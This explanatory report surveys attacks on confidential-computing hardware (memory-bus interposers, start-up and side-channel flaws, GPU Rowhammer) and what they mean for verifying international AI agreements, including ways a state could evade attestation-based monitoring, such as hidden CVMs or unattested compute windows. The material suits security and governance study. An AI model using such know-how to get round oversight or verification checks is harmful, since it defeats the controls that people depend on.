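Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested a single H100 assigned to a CVM on an AMD server. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver but keeps closed the GPU's firmware and much of CUDA, its programming platform. The team added monitoring code to the open parts, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

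The researchers first tested the barrier around the control registers by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the window through which a host normally manages the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do. The scan did not try to change them. These registers are worth investigating because two attacks on AMD's start-up, BreakFAST and Staleus, began with settings that AMD had left within the hypervisor's reach.

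The team then traced six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU:

| Traffic | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but queue positions and message headers exposed |
| Memory transfers by that processor | Contents encrypted, but timing reveals large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but a position counter is visible |
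| Shared CPU and GPU memory management | Most data encrypted, but parts of the set-up channel exposed |
| Commands to wipe memory | Signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

A host can easily find the exposed command queue. The table listing the queue's addresses begins with the table's own address, so the host can search memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address. It can then see when the driver sends commands and sometimes infer their type. It can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

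Separately, a host might use the unprotected completion signals to make the driver treat a GPU memory wipe as finished when it is not. The damage would probably be limited, because the GPU also wipes its memory and deletes its keys before a reset makes the memory visible again.

These are weaknesses in the design, but Gu and colleagues did not use them to steal a prompt or a model's weights. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions and hiding the timing differences. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team, but their paper records no reply. Newer drivers have separate keys for wiping memory, though one of them, an encryption key, was still unused.

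The last row of the table matters most because it covers the path that users' data and model weights take. The researchers saw CUDA fetch keys and call encryption functions, but had to infer the rest. Asad and Grunseid later found indirect evidence on a B200. While 8.25 gibibytes of data moved from the GPU to the CPU, they counted decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, suggesting that the bulk data was encrypted. The count doesn't show how well Nvidia's closed software manages the keys, and their study measured performance rather than auditing security.

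### Attacks on GPUs outside confidential mode

Other researchers have attacked GPUs without testing the confidential mode. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. Flipping bits in a GPU's page tables let an ordinary program read and change all the GPU's memory. The researchers stole cryptographic keys and language-model weights, then took over the host computer. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. Nvidia told them it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

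Nvidia had recommended error correction against Rowhammer attacks for a year, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). In August 2026 another attack, GPUThor, defeated error correction on the same card, the RTX A6000, and gained full control of the host (*New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, The Hacker News, 2026).

Neither result shows that an H100 is vulnerable. Its on-package memory is of a different type, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on that type. They note, however, that Nvidia's notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. An attacker would also have to run a program on the victim's GPU, but in confidential mode the victim's CVM has that GPU to itself.

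Song, Cao and colleagues' *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026) describes a timing attack that does not need access to the victim's GPU. The team gave an attacker and a victim separate GPUs in one machine, as if each had rented one. The attacker's program timed its own reads from the machine's main memory. These reads slowed down when the victim's GPU was writing to that memory. From the length of each slowdown, the team estimated the length of a language model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.99. If the model's refusals were shorter than its answers, they could also tell whether it had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy.

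The attack worked only when the model kept sending data to main memory, and about a third of the complete trials failed. A production system with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably. Encryption hides the contents of traffic but not its timing, so confidential mode may not prevent this leak. A host that controls the machine also has better ways to measure traffic than another tenant does.

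Nvidia has closed some of these channels by disabling the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode. Ansari notes that the counters were built for debugging, although some proposals would use them to meter AI computing. A developer mode leaves them on, so a verifier should reject a GPU running in that mode. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds no systematic study of the side channels that several steps specific to language models create in TEEs, such as reusing stored computations from earlier text. The choice of experts, which would add substantial overhead to hide on a CPU, is similarly unexamined on GPUs.

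### How far the CPU findings carry over

The cheap memory attacks do not transfer directly to the GPU, because its memory is inside the package and has no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia does not promise protection against such sophisticated physical attacks. However, an attacker who succeeded on an H100 would find the data unencrypted and would not need a dictionary to decode it. A state that owned thousands of GPUs could also sacrifice some while learning how to carry out the attack.

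Attacks on CVMs also threaten GPU workloads, because the CVM holds the GPU's session keys and handles data before and after the GPU processes it. TDXRay, for example, reads prompts from the tokenizer on the main processor, so even a perfectly secure GPU would not prevent it. Anyone relying on a service that uses both chips must trust the GPU's components in addition to the main processor's, whose weaknesses all remain.

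It is less clear whether attacks on signing keys and start-up would work on a GPU. Researchers broke these protections on AMD's processors by lowering the voltage, and the GPU has the same combination of a secret in its fuses and permanent code that checks signatures. None of the GPU studies described here tried this attack, and TEE.fail borrowed a genuine GPU report instead of forging one. As with Intel's start-up, the shorter list of known flaws is weak evidence of safety, because the GPU's firmware is closed and researchers have studied it less.

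### Accelerators from other companies

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's TEE as the only one for accelerators that was entering large-scale use, with confidential H100s available from Microsoft and Google. Researchers have also proposed TEEs for other designs. Gu and colleagues list Graviton (2018) and later projects on specialised AI chips. Graviton's developers could test it only in emulation because they could not modify Nvidia's hardware. These projects show that other accelerators could have TEEs, but they are not independent tests of products on sale.

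None of the security studies described here examined an accelerator from Google, AMD or Huawei. The H100 results cannot replace tests of those accelerators, because each company has its own firmware, keys and links between chips. An agreement that covered several makes of accelerator would need separate evidence for each.

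## What each attack costs and what can be repaired

Equipment is rarely an obstacle for an attacker. The interposers cost at most $1,000, and most software attacks need only the server, though two use a graphics card. The attacks differ much more in the access they require and in who, if anyone, can repair the flaw.

| Attack class | Access needed | Equipment | Reliability in tests | What falls | Repair |
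|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening interposers (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Host software and physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel key in 3 to 15 minutes | Secrets; attestation on Intel | New silicon or guarded premises |
| Tampering interposers (Battering RAM, DDRop) | Host software and brief physical access, or the supply chain | $50 to $159 | DDRop took control of page tables every time | Secrets, integrity, attestation | New silicon or guarded premises |
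| False memory size (BadRAM) | Host software and one-time access to a module | About $10 | No element of chance | Integrity, attestation | Patch |
| Start-up and routing (RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Mior) | Host software; also the BIOS for Fabricked and Mior | None, or a graphics card | Mior 1,000 out of 1,000; BreakFAST 100,000 out of 100,000 | Secrets, integrity, attestation | Patch |
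| Observation (TDXRay, CounterSEVeillance) | Host software | None | TDXRay recovered 57 to 63% of short prompts perfectly | Secrets | Rewritten applications; new silicon for some |
| Processor leaks (Foreshadow, SKYFALL) | Host software | None | Depends on timing | Secrets; attestation for Foreshadow | Patch |
| Induced faults (Heckler, WeSee, CacheWarp, StackWarp) | Host software | None | Depends on timing | Integrity, then secrets | Patch |
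| Theft of the root secret (EPYC Milan) | Host software and the firmware flash chip | None | One success lasts for the life of the chip | Attestation | New silicon |
| Relayed attestation | The network path and a stolen connection key | None | Works once the key leaks | Secrets | Patch |

These results hold for the conditions that each team tested. DDRop, for example, achieves less in TDX's stronger integrity mode.

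### Four attackers

An outside criminal usually starts as a tenant or as an intruder on the network. None of the attacks in the table works from a rented virtual machine alone, so the criminal must first break into the host. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers did part of this from a virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. They read 127 gigabytes of the host's memory through a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Confidential computing helps most in cases like this, because a CVM's private memory should appear only as ciphertext or fixed values, while ordinary customers' data is readable.

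A criminal who gained full control of the hypervisor could use Staleus, but only on a server without the fix. Fabricked and Mior also require control of the BIOS, which is harder to get but still attainable. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' AI models independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the standard behind modern BIOSes. The flaw can bypass Secure Boot, which is meant to stop unapproved software from running at start-up, and manufacturers were still releasing updates in December 2026. It is not an attack on a TEE, but it suggests that an intruder may be able to tamper with start-up on someone else's server.

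If clients accept an attestation report from any genuine chip, an attacker can use an interposer on a server they own, without entering the victim's building. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't prevent this.

A rogue cloud employee starts with more access. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can attempt the software attacks, and a technician can fit an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this takes minutes for DDRop. The interposer attacks need both hypervisor control and physical access, so a company that separates the two jobs forces a rogue employee to find an accomplice. Prompt updates block most of the software attacks. For StackWarp, Zhang and colleagues also advised operators to consider temporarily turning off simultaneous multithreading for CVMs whose integrity matters most.

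A dishonest cloud operator has every kind of access in the table and decides when to install patches. It may not need an attack, since the cloud company often supplies the first firmware that runs inside a CVM, as ANSSI points out. In October 2025 the agency found no cloud service for CVMs that let customers check the whole start-up chain, and warned that a rogue administrator could insert code in the parts customers can't check. Many customers also use the company's own databases and key-management services, so they must trust the company's whole environment. An operator risks lawsuits, lost business and exposure by its employees, but these deterrents are separate from the hardware.

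A state that owns the building can use all the same methods without worrying about customers or courts. It can spend months on an attack and destroy chips to learn how they work. Guarding the premises doesn't stop the state, because it employs the guards. If the chip company is within its jurisdiction, the state may also be able to demand signing keys.

### Evidence of use outside research

The published accounts of these attacks describe experiments by researchers. According to Particle News, the TEE.fail researchers reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. But a successful attack might never be discovered. For example, DDRop's debug attack and reports signed with stolen keys give the victim no sign that anything is wrong.

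Cloud companies can miss attacks too. Google and Amazon let researchers run L1TF Reloaded, an attack on ordinary virtual machines, in their public clouds for weeks, and neither company's monitoring detected it.

Some attacks leave evidence. An interposer is visible until someone removes it, stealing Milan's root secret permanently alters fuses, and TDXRay causes an unusual number of page faults. A CVM can count its own page faults, but only the operator can inspect the hardware, so a customer who suspects the operator would have to rely on the operator for most of the evidence.

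Easier methods may also make these attacks unnecessary. ANSSI notes that confidential computing does not protect against weak passwords or flaws in the customer's application, and a thief who finds one has no reason to build an interposer. The lack of known cases is some evidence that ordinary criminals rarely use these attacks, since criminals often reveal a theft by selling the data or demanding a ransom. It is very weak evidence about states and operators, who would keep a theft secret.

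### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel both state in writing that their protections do not cover interposer attacks. AMD does so in a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. The vendors can fairly say that customers could have read these limits before buying.

They can also argue that resisting physical attack requires a different kind of product. Unmitigated Risk describes the IBM 4758, a security computer from the late 1990s that erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A comparable enclosure would be much harder to build around a large server whose owner needs to replace memory modules.

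De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and the provider can open its own servers. Unmitigated Risk summarizes the marketing as "even the infrastructure provider cannot access your data". ANSSI says that commercial providers often present the technology as equal to running software on the customer's own premises, a claim that would imply resistance to physical attack.

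The history of SGX supports the researchers. Unmitigated Risk says Intel designed SGX for jobs such as protecting films on a home computer, where the attacker owns the computer and can open the case. Intel left that design's freshness protection out of its server version just as customers were relying on SGX to protect them from cloud companies.

AMD sometimes responds to physical attacks with firmware updates, even though its threat model excludes them. It released firmware against BadRAM and, as a defence-in-depth measure, against a physical attack on the secure processor. It has refused to fix Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which exploit the memory encryption itself. AMD seems to apply the exclusion most firmly when firmware cannot solve the problem.

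The vendors have therefore kept to their written terms, but those terms do not cover what many customers buy the product for. Vendors could more accurately advertise that the product protects data from the operator's software.

#### The case for using it anyway

ANSSI calls CVMs "a net benefit in most cases", even without attestation. They make it harder for other tenants to steal data through side channels and for malware with administrator rights to read memory directly. They also protect against cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads the data that remains in memory after a machine loses power.

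The agency does not consider this enough for highly sensitive work. As of October 2025, none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. ANSSI also says that confidential computing alone does not meet the requirements in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its security standard for cloud companies. It recommends dedicated hardware to customers who distrust their provider, and still sees confidential computing as a useful addition there.

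Unmitigated Risk criticises the marketing of confidential computing but defends the technology. It cites the messaging service Signal, which uses SGX so that its own servers cannot see who is contacting whom. It argues that most organisations are defending against curious administrators and compromised software, and that confidential computing significantly improves protection against both. It calls the technology only a partial mitigation against a well-funded attacker with physical access.

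This is a good argument for ordinary cloud customers. The KVM flaw shows that hosts can leak their tenants' memory on a large scale, and a CVM reduces that danger without any help from the provider's management. A customer should still ask what happens if the protection fails, because an added layer is useful only if something else also protects the data.

### How quickly patches arrive

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD dates its first server fix, for Zen 5, to 26 November and its last, for Zen 4, to 15 December, about three to four and a half months after the report. AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, 120 days after the last server fix, which gave manufacturers and owners time to install the updates. Owners of embedded Zen 5 chips were worse off because the bulletin gave only an April target for their fix.

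Fixes for other reported attacks took a similar time or longer. AMD learned of Staleus in September 2025, according to Schlüter and Shinde, and included the fix in the same packages as Fabricked's. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about RMPocalypse in February 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the release of fixes in October. For StackWarp, The Hacker News dates the microcode updates to July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026, but fixes for some embedded chips were not available until April.

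Mior and SKYFALL became public before all the fixes had reached server makers. The Hacker News reported on both attacks on 13 November 2026, three months after the date on AMD's first fixes. The full platform firmware was still due, in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. Customers need a BIOS update from their server maker, and manufacturers were slow to supply updates for earlier SGX flaws, so many machines probably remained vulnerable to Mior for weeks after its publication.

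New flaws also keep appearing. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 50 advisories from Intel and AMD in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Most of the vulnerabilities may be unrelated to TEEs, but a client that sets a minimum firmware version once and never raises it will soon accept machines with known flaws.

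### The cost of restoring freshness

No patch can add freshness to the memory encryption in today's servers. A future chip could bring back SGX's tree of counters, but the tree takes up space. In the original design each added level multiplied coverage by eight. If a group of eight counters takes up as much room as one block of data, the counters need

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the memory they protect. For 1 terabyte of data, that is about 146 gigabytes, not including the authentication codes.

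The tree would also slow memory down, by an amount that depends on the program and the chip's design. The memory it takes up would be enough to matter to a cloud company that rents out memory by the gigabyte.

A cheaper chip could keep the counters but leave out the tree. Each write would then produce a new ciphertext, which would defeat the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. An interposer could still replay old data together with its old counter, so attacks like DDRop would remain possible. Putting the memory inside the processor package, as GPUs do, would remove the slot that an interposer needs, but owners could no longer replace or add modules. All three options require new hardware, so owners of current servers have to rely on keeping attackers away from the machines.

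### Vouching for a machine's owner or location

Because ordinary attestation says nothing about a machine's surroundings, several schemes add a statement from someone who claims to know them. TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in 2026, works in four steps:

1. The organisation that manages a server reads the chip's permanent identifier from its attestation evidence.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
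3. A client checks the server's attestation report as usual.
4. The client compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the report or in the chip vendor's certificate.

The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. Like a list of approved chips, it stops an attacker who has stolen a key from another chip. When the organisation sells a server, it can revoke its own certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

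Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements use the same idea, with a certificate signed by the machine's owner, but they cover only SGX and TDX. AMD's alternative attestation key for cloud companies ties a report to a particular company, but it works only on SEV-SNP. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version in emulation.

*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, a scheme that adds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started and signs that record. The cloud company certifies the TPM, which may be a separate chip or software on the host. Sakurai cites delays of about 550 milliseconds for the chip and 300 for the software, and warns that a TPM introduces its own weaknesses.

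The most expensive of the schemes is the Proof of Cloud Alliance's shared registry, which matches chip identifiers to physical locations. To register a machine, its owner needs evidence such as a visit from alliance members or a radio tag that shows tampering, and additions require a majority vote.

| Scheme | Evidence it adds | Whom the user must newly trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud companies | A signing key tied to one company | The cloud company, to guard its machines |
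| Intel's ownership endorsements | A certificate from the owner | The owner |
| TEE Anchor | A certificate from the managing organisation | That organisation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A TPM that the cloud company has certified | The cloud company and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A registry of chips and locations | A majority of the alliance's members |

All five schemes can expose an outside criminal who buys a server and pretends it belongs to a reputable cloud company. They protect much less against people who already have physical access to the approved machines. Sakurai assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organisation's servers. A certificate from the owner also doesn't protect against a dishonest owner, who would sign it anyway. Only the alliance uses outside witnesses, but a visit shows a machine's state only on that day, and an operator could install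 an interposer the next.

These schemes work best when the machine's owner has no stake in the result. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025) proposes one such use. Researchers would run their code in a TDX machine at a public cloud company and send the journal an attestation that the code had produced the reported results. In a pilot, this cost $1.35 to $1.80 per paper on average. A researcher may want to cheat but does not control the hardware, and the cloud company that does has little reason to falsify a stranger's paper. If the journal also accepted attestations from researchers' own servers, a dishonest researcher could forge one with an interposer. The journal would therefore need proof that the machine belonged to a cloud company, which any of the ownership schemes that supports TDX could provide.

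## What the attacks mean for verifying AI rules

Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy any powerful AI model until it passes a shared set of safety tests. Each wants evidence that the other is keeping the agreement, but neither will hand over its models or its users' data. Confidential computing is attractive because it is meant to provide this evidence without revealing the models or data.

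A verifier could use a TEE for three jobs. The simplest is to prove which model and code a machine ran, by attesting to their hashes along with the output. A TEE could also run a confidential evaluation, in which the prover loads a secret model, the verifier loads secret tests, and only the score comes out. Finally, a TEE could recompute a sample of past work. The prover sends the verifier a hash of each workload as it happens, which commits the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier later picks some workloads at random, and the prover loads their data into the TEE, which reruns the computation and checks whether the output is the same.

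Recomputation can give slightly different results because AI chips round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on arms-control-style checks, lists what determines the order, such as the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model answers requests. If the prover logs it, another machine can reproduce the output exactly. The draft's author has shown this for a small language model.

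### Confidential evaluation in practice

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of a confidential evaluation at the University of Cambridge:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image. The model's owner and the auditor check its attestation, then one sends an encrypted model and the other encrypted tests.
2. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a restricted area from which hostile code in the model or the tests cannot interfere with the rest.
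3. It publishes the score with an attestation containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
4. When a user later connects, another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the score.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, which had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, mostly because it used a CPU. In later tests, large models running on confidential GPUs answered only a few percent more slowly than without the protection, so the extra cost is not a lasting obstacle.

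The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the team tested a compressed version. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they behave alike. If a treaty limited a dangerous ability, a compressed model might pass a test that the deployed model would fail.

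Schnabl and colleagues also rely on memory encryption to protect data in use from physical attackers. Interposer attacks have since shown that this is too optimistic for Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

#### Trials between organisations

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried out a confidential evaluation between two organisations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the set-up, which used an AMD SEV-SNP machine and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using invented sample data, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code before it ran. Attestation services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the hardware.

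The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so most of the time was spent getting people to agree about the code. The trial did not hide the model's architecture. It showed that two organisations can run the procedure together, but it did not show that the hardware would protect a secret valuable enough for someone to try to steal.

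The next trial used real secrets when the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. Hiding the prompts matters because a developer who sees a test in advance can train a model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators too poorly for others to trust their results.

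But the evaluation ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators' prompts were on machines owned by the company that was not supposed to see them. Google has a reputation to protect and little reason to attack its own servers to read a few test questions. A state that wants to hide a forbidden model has much stronger reasons to attack its own machines.

### When the prover owns the chips

Confidential computing normally protects a customer's data from the host. In treaty verification, the prover is both the customer and the host, and it has no incentive to protect the TEE because a successful attack would let it cheat. The physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models are therefore among the first a verifier has to consider. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that anti-tamper methods may need to withstand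 attacks by states.

The verifier is also a threat. *A system overview* makes the worst-case assumption that each side is a government working with all its domestic companies. One wants to break the rules unnoticed, and the other wants to use the inspection to steal models, code and training data. One safeguard is to limit an evaluation's output. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", a million tests return a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold the weights of a large model, but enough to reveal a short secret, such as a password or a trick used in training.

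AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, which also complicates verification between the United States and China. If China were checking the United States, it would have to consider that Washington might compel one of these companies to certify a false attestation key. If the United States were checking China, China would have to consider that the companies' chips might contain a back door for stealing its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, but using Huawei's chips would give the United States the same worries instead. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

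### Leaked secrets and forged reports

An attack that reads data and an attack that forges a report hurt different parties, depending on who can tamper with the machine:

| Who can tamper | Harm from a leak | Harm from a forged report |
|---|---|---|
| Prover, on its own premises | The prover learns the verifier's secret tests | The verifier accepts a violation |
| Verifier, on its own premises | The verifier steals the prover's model or data | The prover faces a false accusation |

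Many of the leaks in earlier sections do little harm when the hardware is on the prover's premises. TDXRay reads users' prompts, for example, but a prover that runs the service could usually log those prompts anyway. Attacks that produce a false report, such as DDRop, Mior and the theft of Milan's root secret, matter most there. An ordinary cloud customer might consider leaks more serious, since the customer's main fear is that someone reads the data.

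The two harms are connected, however. Someone who steals a signing key can forge reports, and a prover who sees leaked tests can train its next model to pass them, in which case a genuine attestation would certify a misleading score. A verifier can limit the damage from leaked tests by making the prover commit to the model's hash before the tests arrive and by using new questions each time. A leak would then come too late to help the prover, unless the prover could also make the TEE run a different model.

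Model theft and forged reports also differ in how much a verifier can do afterwards. Nobody can recall a stolen model, because the thief can make unlimited copies. A verifier that discovers a forgery method can recheck old reports if it kept other evidence to compare them with.

Some safeguards against forgery make leaks more likely. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of TEE, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. Suppose that a verifier demands matching results from three makes, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each. If the chances are independent, the attacker can forge all three reports with probability

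0.1³ = 0.1%

but one broken TEE is enough to leak the model or the tests, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The researchers acknowledge this trade-off. The forgery figure is also optimistic because the chances are not really independent. For example, DDRop's interposer worked on both Intel and AMD machines, although it forged attestations only on Intel's.

### Work that nobody attests to

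Even a TEE that nobody can break would leave a large gap. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that a verifier must check:

- The prover really did the AI work that it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- The prover has no undeclared data centres that could break the rules.

Attestation helps with the first two. The last two concern completeness, and an attestation gives no information about machines or periods it does not cover. Gloria Z points out that a host could start a second CVM with a different model and no monitoring. The CVMs are isolated from each other, so the monitored one cannot detect the other. A host could also use the same GPU for both jobs in turn. It could run approved work for 99 percent of the day, reset the GPU, and run forbidden work for the remaining 14 minutes or so, and every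 attestation the verifier received would still be true.

Gloria Z shows how much a small hidden share could achieve. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that the host hides 1% of the capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Gloria Z did this work as a fellow, has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden share would reach it in

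10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Real training rarely uses a chip's full speed. At 40% of full speed, reaching the threshold would take about 290 days. If the prover hid the same share of capacity in each of ten such data centres and combined the work, it would take about 12 days at full speed. To keep one data centre from reaching the threshold within three years, a verifier would have to limit hidden work to about 0.1% of capacity.

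Some proposals aim for less precision than this. Baker and colleagues focus on violations that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1% of 10,000 GPUs is only 100. They warn that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors. A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs much better accounting than one that covers only the largest training runs.

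#### Ways to account for the rest

One way to close the gap within a data centre is to control everything a chip does instead of relying on a report from one CVM. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. If nobody could switch off secure boot without leaving evidence, that software could record every workload and sign the records. Baker and colleagues outline such a scheme, but identifying models and data that a prover has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

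Other methods test the chips from outside. A verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. A machine that had overwritten some of the data to make room for a hidden model could not answer in time. According to *A system overview*, filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a data centre's network. If it cannot, a server could pass the test by fetching the missing data from its neighbour.

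None of this reveals a data centre that the prover never declared. To find one, a verifier would need to track chips from the factory onwards, or rely on satellite images, intelligence and insiders.

### How much each proposal relies on the chip

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, propose six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to cover all four claims on its own:

| Layer | Source of evidence | Role of the AI chips' security |
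|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Records that the chips sign | Essential |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Not required |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Not required |
| Interviews | Questioning of employees | Not required |
| Intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Not required |

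Confidential computing is useful in this scheme, but no layer depends on it. Even the on-chip layer strictly requires only secure boot, though confidential computing also helps. The researchers have little confidence in today's on-chip features and note that fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A cheater can choose the violation that a verification layer is least likely to catch. If the layer had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheater would build a hidden data centre, and a better TEE would not improve the 20% chance of finding it. This is the strongest reason not to judge a whole verification system by the quality of its attestation.

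Some layers are also closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues expect that provers will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

#### A data centre that both sides control

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases verification on a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The prover's own machines produce only commitments to their work. The prover then brings selected data to the neutral site, which checks that the data matches the commitments and runs the verifier's secret tests on it, without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

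They describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, which could make it quicker to introduce. The other uses new networking hardware that records all traffic. A treaty could use both, so that a flaw in one would not make the evidence worthless. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

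The neutral site settles where to run the tests, but it cannot correct a false commitment. A prover that had broken its own TEEs could do forbidden work, commit to invented records of approved work, and bring matching data to the neutral site. To prevent this, the Oxford plan has both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously, which should stop anyone from fitting an interposer. These checks would be less effective against attacks like BreakFAST and Staleus, which need only control of the hypervisor, so inspectors would also have to control the software and the updates.

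#### A guard around each chip

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip. In the version Ansari describes, this processor monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip and sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secrets and can disable itself permanently. The designers recommend open-source security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders can examine the design.

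This design addresses two weaknesses of an ordinary TEE. The guarantee processor monitors the whole chip, whereas a TEE reports on only one protected program, so it is much harder to hide work on that chip. The enclosure is also meant to resist physical attacks by the owner, which Intel and AMD don't claim to defend against. But the design would take years to develop, and every instruction would have to pass through a device whose effect on speed nobody has measured.

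The enclosure may also be breakable. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they got hold of. A state could buy or seize many FlexHEG devices and learn to open them. Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that resists it absolutely. This seems more achievable, but it works only if inspectors regularly check the devices.

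Ansari puts both FlexHEG and TEE attestation for AI governance in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. TEE attestation already exists as a product for cloud customers, so the rating reflects the gap between that product and one that could withstand attacks by a state.

#### Chips that outsiders can examine

Gloria Z is more hopeful about TEEs and sees auditability as the main obstacle. Outsiders cannot inspect how vendors design and make chips, or who has had access to the keys. An attestation therefore replaces trust in the operator with trust in the vendor. Gloria Z considers the known attacks numerous but fixable, and expects open chip designs and years of testing to help. Companies that sell private AI services already need customers to believe their attestations, so they have a commercial reason to pay for some of this work.

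Open designs would help rule out back doors, but they would not have prevented the attacks on the memory bus, because a fully open chip with the same memory encryption would fail in the same way. A treaty would need chips that outsiders can examine and that are also designed to resist attacks by their owners.

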